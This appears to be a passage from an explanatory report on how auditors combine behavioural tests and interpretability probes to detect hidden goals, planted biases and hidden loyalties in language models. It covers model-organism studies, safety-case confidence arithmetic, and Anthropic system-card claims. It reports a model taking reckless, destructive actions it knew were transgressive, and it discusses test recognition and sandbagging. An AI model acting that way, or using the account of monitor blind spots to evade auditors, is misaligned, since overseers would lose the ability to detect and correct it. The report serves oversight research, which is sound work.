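In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two small models, using seven training recipes and three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. To keep the strength of each habit roughly constant, they adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points.

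The internal readings still varied widely between recipes, and the same recipe could make one habit hard to detect and another easy. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation, although the team ran that check only on the cake models.

Habits were particularly hard to identify in models that had learned them second-hand. The team trained a fresh model of a different make on an organism's answers. On average, an investigator using an activation oracle identified the habit in 41.1 per cent of attempts on the original organisms and only 16.3 per cent of attempts on the second-hand ones. The rate was lowest, at 5.6 per cent, when the original had been trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The team suggests that the second-hand models didn't pick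 up the marks of an artificial data set because they learned from text in an ordinary style.

These figures show how much a joint miss rate can depend on the recipe. The team also checked that an investigator who read only ordinary answers on unrelated subjects could almost never guess the habit. If that very weak behavioural test were paired with the activation oracle, both would miss the habit about 59 per cent of the time on the original organisms and 84 per cent on the second-hand ones.

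Szablewski and colleagues also question whether adding unrelated data makes organisms more realistic. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, adding an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered success in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because Minder and colleagues used other tools, and the usable results for one of those, the logit lens, tended to support it. But a team can't assume that mixing in unrelated data makes its organisms a fair test. Both models in the newer study have only about a billion parameters, and effects in larger models may differ.

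### The clinical-bias models

The largest recent set comes from *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), a study of how training affects both kinds of method. The team gave Llama 3.1 8B one of three biases in answering multiple-choice medical questions. Regardless of the evidence in the case, the model diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, or prefers low doses for Asian patients.

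The team trained 603 candidate models and kept the 163 in which the bias was strong and specific. For age and race, a model had to choose the biased answer in at least 60 per cent of cases with the relevant kind of patient and at most 30 per cent of other cases. For gender, the limits were 75 and 5 per cent.

An investigator agent saw ten of a model's answers and could then question the model for up to 15 turns. A judge scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The agent did best on race and worst on age. This is largely explained by the models' written reasoning, which used the patient's race in 79 per cent of biased answers, gender in 44 per cent and age in 9 per cent. Across all the models, the correlation between how often the reasoning used the relevant attribute and the agent's score without internal tools was 0.79.

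The internal tools helped on race, where the agent needed them least, but steering towards honesty lowered the agent's score on age by 0.21 points. In one age-bias model, the steered answer mentioned lithium, a drug that did not appear in the case. The agent then spent the whole run pursuing the theory that the model was biased towards lithium for bipolar disorder and never tested whether the patient's age affected the model's answers.

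This suggests that the same biases are hard for both kinds of method, which would make their misses overlap. The joint miss rate can't be calculated from this study, because the agent always had behavioural access when it used an internal tool. The study also used only one agent, which was fairly passive and took an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns when it had no internal tools. Some of the shared difficulty may therefore come from the agent.

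The training recipe also changed what the methods could find. Ordinary training on example answers damaged the models' medical knowledge more than DPO did. Among the age-bias models, those trained on examples kept 74 per cent of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions, and those trained with DPO kept 88 per cent. The loss matters because it was related to what each method revealed:

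- Among the 61 race-bias models, those with better medical accuracy mentioned race more in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.34). The Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, also found more words related to the bias in their activations (0.49).
- Among the 59 gender-bias models, those with better general chat quality showed fewer such words in their activations (−0.40), and the agent scored lower on them without internal tools (−0.37).

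Within each bias, the behavioural and internal evidence moved in the same direction. A training recipe that damages a model can therefore make both methods do worse on it, or both do better, and the resulting overlap would reflect the training more than the methods. The evidence for this is still weak because the relationships are correlations, their direction differs between biases, and only one of the 60 correlations with the agent's scores remained significant after the team corrected for multiple tests.

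Minder and colleagues recommend adding ordinary chat data as a remedy. In the models trained with DPO, this raised the share of reasoning that used bullet points from 2.4 to 11.1 per cent, which makes an organism easier to tell from an ordinary model. The activations of these organisms had hardly any readable traces even without the added data. The team got better results by averaging a DPO-trained model's weights with those of the original. In one age-bias model, the bias stayed about as strong when the trained weights made up 80 per cent of the average, but fell below the team's threshold at 60 per cent.

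The same team retrained 80 of the small models from *Pando*, the study in which the logit lens gave no reliable gain. The released versions scored only 86 per cent as high as their base model on a test of chat quality. Retraining with DPO repaired much of the damage, and the lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities improved most. The lens's poor results in the original study may therefore be partly due to the test models themselves. Narrow training can make one internal method look too good and another too bad, so auditors can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the miss rate.

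### Building a fairer set of models

A team that measures its own pair of methods can reduce these problems by planting each behaviour with several recipes, including a second-hand version, and checking that all versions show the behaviour about equally often. It should also compare each model organism's general abilities with the original model's. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for three of their retrained models. These kept 95.4 per cent of the original's performance on instruction-following tests but sometimes invented facts or went off topic.

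Auditors should then tabulate the results separately for each recipe. Pooling easy and hard organisms can make the two methods' misses look correlated, just as mixing easy and hard problems does. A real model with a hidden problem might resemble the harder organisms, so unless the auditors know which recipe is closest to the developer's own training, they should use the highest joint miss rate among the recipes.

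Real failures can add a few cases that nobody planted. When a developer discovers a problem in one of its models, it can keep that version and ask two teams who haven't heard about the problem to audit it, each with one method. Such cases will be rare, and they will over-represent problems that were easy to notice. But if both methods pass a model whose problem users found within a week, the auditors learn that both can miss the same real problem, which they couldn't have learned from models with planted problems.

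## Stating and judging the combined claim

The person deciding whether to release the government adviser needs a claim about the model, such as "it probably has no hidden loyalty", and not just a report that both methods came back clean. They also need a way to judge how well the two results support that claim. Safety engineers face the same task when they give a regulator two separate arguments that a system is safe.

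### Two arguments for one claim

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, call this a two-legged argument. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used one for the protection system's software. One leg relied on the quality of the design process, and the other on analysing and testing the finished software.

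Each leg of the argument combines evidence with assumptions. A clean behavioural test supports the claim about the adviser only if the test conversations include situations that trigger the loyalty. A clean probe result supports it only if the loyalty produces signals like those in the probe's training examples.

Suppose that when a leg's assumptions hold and its evidence is favourable, the claim still has a chance α of being false. Let *p* be the chance that the assumptions don't hold, and assume the worst, that the claim is then always false. The doubt that remains after one leg is at most:

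α(1 − *p*) + *p*

If α and *p* are both 10 per cent, the doubt is 19 per cent. Running more test conversations can reduce α but not *p*, so it can't bring the doubt below 10 per cent.

For two similar legs, let *r* be the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. If two sound legs count for no more than one, the doubt is at most:

α(1 − *r*) + *r*

| How the two sets of assumptions fail | Chance that both are false | Doubt after two legs |
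|---|---|---|
| Always together | 10% | 19% |
| Often together | 5% | 14.5% |
| Together as often as independence predicts | 1% | 10.9% |
| Half as often as independence predicts | 0.5% | 10.45% |
| Never together | 0% | 10% |

In this calculation, the second leg helps only when the first leg's assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood also try the opposite extreme, in which two sound legs make the claim certain. If the legs' assumptions are independent, the doubt then falls to 2.8 per cent, but they call this perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

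They also doubt that the assumptions would be independent. If one turns out to be false, the people who made the argument may not understand the system well, and their other assumptions become less credible too. Auditors who discover that no test conversation mentioned the treaty should wonder whether the probe's training examples also left it out. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that even physicists, whose rivals check their work, were overconfident about the accuracy of physical constants for more than a century.

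A second leg is worth much more if it would prove the claim whenever its assumptions held. When Bloomfield and Littlewood pair statistical testing with a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification, the doubt falls to 1.9 per cent, from 19 per cent for testing alone and 10 per cent for the proof alone. Auditors can't count on such a gain, because neither a behavioural test nor a probe can prove that a model has no hidden loyalty.

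### When good news lowers confidence

Shared doubts have an even larger effect in the model from *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007). The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. In one leg of the argument, engineers run 4,602 tests without seeing a failure, and an oracle decides whether each output is correct. In the other leg, they verify mathematically that the program matches its specification.

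The oracle and the specification may both be wrong, and if one is wrong, the other probably is too. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every program passes verification against a wrong specification.

With one set of starting beliefs, verification alone and testing alone each leave a doubt of 12 per cent, and the two together leave 4.5 per cent. With another set, verification alone leaves 12 per cent, testing alone leaves 7.4 per cent and the two together leave 6.2 per cent, so verification adds little to testing.

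The link between the oracle and the specification can matter far more than this. In another calculation, the specification has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Two favourable results then leave a doubt of 0.02 per cent if the oracle would still be right in those cases, but 9.8 per cent if the oracle would be wrong whenever the specification is.

A favourable second result can even lower confidence in the claim. In the example below, the engineers run 10,006 tests without a failure.

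| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None yet | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| Successful testing | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

An engineer who already has the test results would be less confident after the program also passes verification. In this example, a program has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing against a correct specification, because few programs are perfect, but it always passes against a wrong one. After the successful tests, a pass raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.04 per cent to 3.7 per cent. A wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle here, so the successful tests also become weaker evidence.

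Favourable evidence of a single kind can also reduce confidence. In another of their examples, 17,921 tests without a failure lower it from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent, because such a long run of successes suggests that the oracle is missing failures.

Littlewood and Wright searched for these cases numerically, and some of the starting beliefs look unrealistic, such as near certainty that the specification is correct. They leave open whether real experts would ever hold beliefs that produce the effect. They found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence.

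A clean result can be a sign that a probe isn't working. Suppose auditors set the threshold so that the probe should flag 1 per cent of honest answers, and it flags none of 1,000. If the answers are independent, a working probe would do this less than once in 20,000 times (0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004). The more likely explanation is that the threshold is wrong or the probe isn't working. Auditors can check by telling the model to lie and seeing whether the scores rise, much as the blue team in the sandbagging game told Oak to underperform. Including this check in the report gives readers a reason to trust the clean result.

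### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

The variety-of-evidence thesis is philosophers' name for the idea that varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than uniform evidence does. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that it isn't always true. In their model, a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random.

Applied to audits, let *g* be the chance that a method works, and *u* the chance that a broken method gives a clean result, whatever the model is like. Two clean results multiply the odds of a problem by one of these factors:

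one method run twice: (1 − *g*)*u*² ÷ (*g* + (1 − *g*)*u*²)

two methods run once each: ((1 − *g*)*u*)² ÷ (*g* + (1 − *g*)*u*)²

The table assumes a 10 per cent prior probability of a problem and a 30 per cent chance that each method works.

| How often a broken method gives a clean result | Chance of a problem after one method twice | Chance of a problem after two methods once each |
|---|---|---|
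| 20% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 6.8% | 4.9% |

In the first row, repeating one method is slightly better than using two different ones. A broken method would give two clean results only 4 per cent of the time, so the second result is good evidence that the method works. With two different methods, there is only one result as evidence that each works.

The second row is closer to most audits, because a broken probe or a test with the wrong prompts usually finds nothing. Repeating one method is better than using two only if *u* is below (1 − 2*g*) ÷ (2(1 − *g*)), which is always less than half. Repetition could therefore be better for a method that raises many false alarms when it fails, but not for one that finds nothing when it fails.

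François Claveau objected in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013) that unreliable sources are often biased in one direction rather than random. When he changed the model to reflect this, two fully independent sources gave stronger confirmation than two fully dependent ones, but between those extremes, more independence did not always strengthen confirmation. Claveau and Grenier reported further exceptions in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2019). Auditors therefore can't assume that a more varied pair of methods is better, and have to consider how each method fails.

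### Putting a number on confidence

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, treat confidence as a person's estimate of the probability that a claim is true. They calculate it only after checking the argument's logic and dealing with reasons it might fail.

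When two independent lines of evidence support the same claim, one rule is to multiply the doubts. If testing gives 95 per cent confidence in the claim and code analysis gives 90 per cent, the doubts are 5 and 10 per cent. Their product is 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent.

For an audit, this works only if doubt means the share of possible problems that a method would miss. The product is then the share that both methods would miss if their failures are independent, and the auditor still has to apply the prior. Multiplying the doubts that remain about a model after each result counts the prior twice. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent prior, a clean probe result alone leaves a 3.2 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty, and a clean behavioural test alone leaves 2.2 per cent. Their product is 0.07 per cent, but the correct figure under independence is 0.66 per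 cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby handle doubt about independence with a separate claim that the two lines are different enough. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident in that claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5 per cent by 0.9 and get 89.5 per cent. They conclude that diversity adds little when its basis is doubtful.

But 89.5 per cent is less than the 95 per cent from testing alone, because the multiplication treats both lines of evidence as worthless if they aren't independent. Even if they overlapped completely, testing would still give 95 per cent. Weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95 = 99.05 per cent. When nobody can justify independence, Bloomfield and Rushby offer the larger of the two confidences as a conservative limit.

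*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case about cyberattacks, which claims that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The argument has seven components that must all be true, so overall confidence of 95 per cent would require about 99.3 per cent in each (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). When confidence is multiplied in this way, a more thorough argument can score lower simply because it spells out more of its steps.

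Barrett and colleagues suggest that confidence could rise if two sources supported the same claim. Their proposed "confidence-building block" would contain an argument that the sources rely on sufficiently different mechanisms and so justify more confidence together than either does alone. The block would be a good place for auditors to defend their choice of methods, but requiring different mechanisms is too weak a test, because methods with different mechanisms can still share prompts and labels. The block should also have to include the shared causes the auditors checked and the overlap they measured in what the methods missed.

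The Delphi method combines experts' estimates. Barrett and colleagues propose using a version of it, with language models in place of the experts, to get the starting probabilities. Using models makes the estimates easier to reproduce but doesn't make them accurate, and the models may share the same mistakes.

### Are these numbers falsely precise?

Some safety researchers think such numbers make judgements look more exact than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a critique by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods of calculating confidence and built examples that gave implausible results. In one example, they cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. An audit calculation with this flaw would give nearly the same result even if nobody believed the auditors had thought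 of the right problems.

The choice of rule for combining confidences also matters. Bloomfield and Rushby compare rules that, for three claims held with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence, give results from 55 to 99.7 per cent. Much of this spread is legitimate, because the lowest figure applies when all three claims must be true and the highest when they are independent reasons for the same conclusion. But an assessor who misjudges how the claims are related can get a figure that is far too high or too low.

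Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject an argument with a hopeless premise before anyone calculated a number. They also point out that words can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. They concede that numbers can also do harm, as when managers relied on risk estimates that were too low before the Challenger disaster.

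They consider the calculations most useful for comparing arguments and finding weak points. In one example, they admit that the probabilities were "plucked from the air", but they could still use the model to identify a poor oracle as a weakness. When they required evidence, before testing began, that the specification was testable, the chance that a faulty program would pass fell from 33 to 13 per cent. The equivalent step in an audit is to check the judge against human labels before relying on its scores.

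This supports using numbers to improve an argument more strongly than it supports publishing a single final figure. Auditors can do better here than most safety engineers because they can count misses on model organisms. But they still have to judge the prior and how well those counts apply to a real model. A report should therefore separate measured figures from judgements and give ranges.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a simple way to include the chance that the whole argument is wrong:

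risk = P(argument holds) × risk if it holds + P(argument fails) × risk without it

With the invented counts from the start of the report and a 10 per cent prior, two clean results leave a 1.3 per cent chance of a loyalty. Suppose that, after seeing the results, the auditors are 80 per cent confident that the counts apply to the adviser. If the counts don't apply, the audit tells them nothing and the chance stays at 10 per cent. The overall chance of a loyalty is then 0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.0 per cent, more than double what it would be if the auditors were sure the counts applied.

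### What the report has to state

A reader needs six pieces of information to check a combined claim. The second column uses the government adviser and the same invented counts.

| Item | What the report should state | What the reader should check |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Loyalty to a foreign state that slants advice to clients | Whether the conclusion is broader than the search, for example "no hidden goals" |
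| Each miss rate, and the models behind it | The behavioural test missed 20 of 100 and the probe 30 of 100, with the base model, training recipes and number of different loyalties | Whether the auditors used the same prompts, thresholds and number of runs on the adviser |
| The joint miss rate, or a limit on it | Both missed 12 of 100, with a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 20 per cent | Whether somebody counted the joint misses or multiplied the two rates |
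| The shared causes | Which prompts, judges and labels the methods had in common, and whether the adviser recognised the tests | Which causes the auditors tested and which they only discussed |
| The access | Who ran each method, for how long, and with which activations, logs and data | What the developer withheld |
| The model version | The exact checkpoint, system prompt and safeguards, and the date of each test | Whether both methods examined the version that the developer released |

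The report should also give both false-alarm rates. With these details, the auditors of the adviser could write:

> Neither method found a hidden loyalty to a foreign state in the released version of the adviser. Of 100 models with a planted loyalty, both methods missed the same 12 (95 per cent interval: 7 to 20 per cent). A reader who previously put the chance of a loyalty at 10 per cent would now put it at about 0.8 to 2.2 per cent, if real loyalties are as easy to find as planted ones. Both methods used the same conversations, and nobody tested whether the adviser recognised them as tests.

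The claim has to be weaker if the auditors know less. If they know both methods' miss rates but not how often both miss the same problem, they can use the smaller rate as an upper limit on the chance that both miss. If they know only one method's miss rate, that rate is the limit. Without any miss rates, they can describe the search and its results but can't attach a probability to them.

Wording can also make a claim go further than its evidence. The checklist from Barrett and colleagues includes equivocation, in which a word has one meaning in the evidence and a stricter one in the conclusion. "Deception" is an obvious risk in audits. When a probe for lying yields the result "no deception found", readers may think this also covers advice that is misleading but literally true.

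Barrett and colleagues also recommend that people outside the company try to break the argument, because the people who wrote it will tend to look for support. They cite an outside review that found a risk of a missile defence system launching by accident. One of the people involved said this was partly because the reviewers were not strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe. An outside reviewer of an audit could start by assuming that the adviser is disloyal and looking for the most likely reason both methods missed it.

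### Reading the claim about Claude Opus 5.5

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It refers readers to its August risk report for the reasoning.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the main behavioural evidence. The model got the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. It was much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it was given. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledges that the testing still has limitations.

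Earlier cards show how the company uses internal readings alongside such tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model contribute to its output. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

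The internal reading of Mythos 5 makes the behavioural finding more serious, because the model was apparently not just making innocent mistakes. But the behavioural tests had already found the problem and the internal reading helped explain it, so the reading is not a second clean result. A reader can't use the agreement between the two methods to estimate how many other problems both would miss.

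The table applies the six items to the claim about Opus 5.5.

| Item | What Anthropic states | What a reader needs to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Which hidden goals or behaviours the tests could have revealed |
| Each miss rate | The best scores so far on the behavioural audit | How often the audit misses planted problems, which a ranking of models can't show |
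| The joint miss rate | A low overall risk | Whether that judgement relies on counted misses or on the assessors' prior beliefs |
| The shared causes | New scenarios based on longer tasks and real incidents | Whether recognising a test changes the results of both methods |
| The access | METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before release | What each evaluator examined, and whether either looked for hidden goals |
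| The model version | Opus 5.5, with some tests on other configurations | Which configuration each alignment result describes |

The last item matters because the card covers several configurations. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production. For simulated influence campaigns, it tested a variant with reduced safety training. These are sensible ways to measure what a model can do, but a result from one configuration may not hold for another.

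The card also reports that outside testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusions about the model's ability to do AI research. That testing supports a claim about capability, so it isn't a second clean result for hidden goals.

These results support the claim that Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier models in Anthropic's scenarios. They don't show how likely it is to have a hidden problem, because a model could also score better by getting better at recognising tests. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic described evaluation awareness as significant and not always put into words. A reader who accepts that the risk is low is therefore relying on the risk report's wider argument as well as the scores.

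The claim also doesn't extend to later models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). In an outside review of their card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the reviewer tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low, but was mainly assessing Anthropic's own evidence, so this agreement is not another clean result.

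The reviewer disagrees with Anthropic about how much Anthropic's models speed up AI research. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research and development by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. The reviewer argues that Anthropic therefore can't be confident that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's threshold.

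METR's estimate was for an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2, although the reviewer considers the two reasonably close in ability. To settle the disagreement, a reader would need to know how likely the values above 2 are and whether the estimate also applies to Mythos 5.2.
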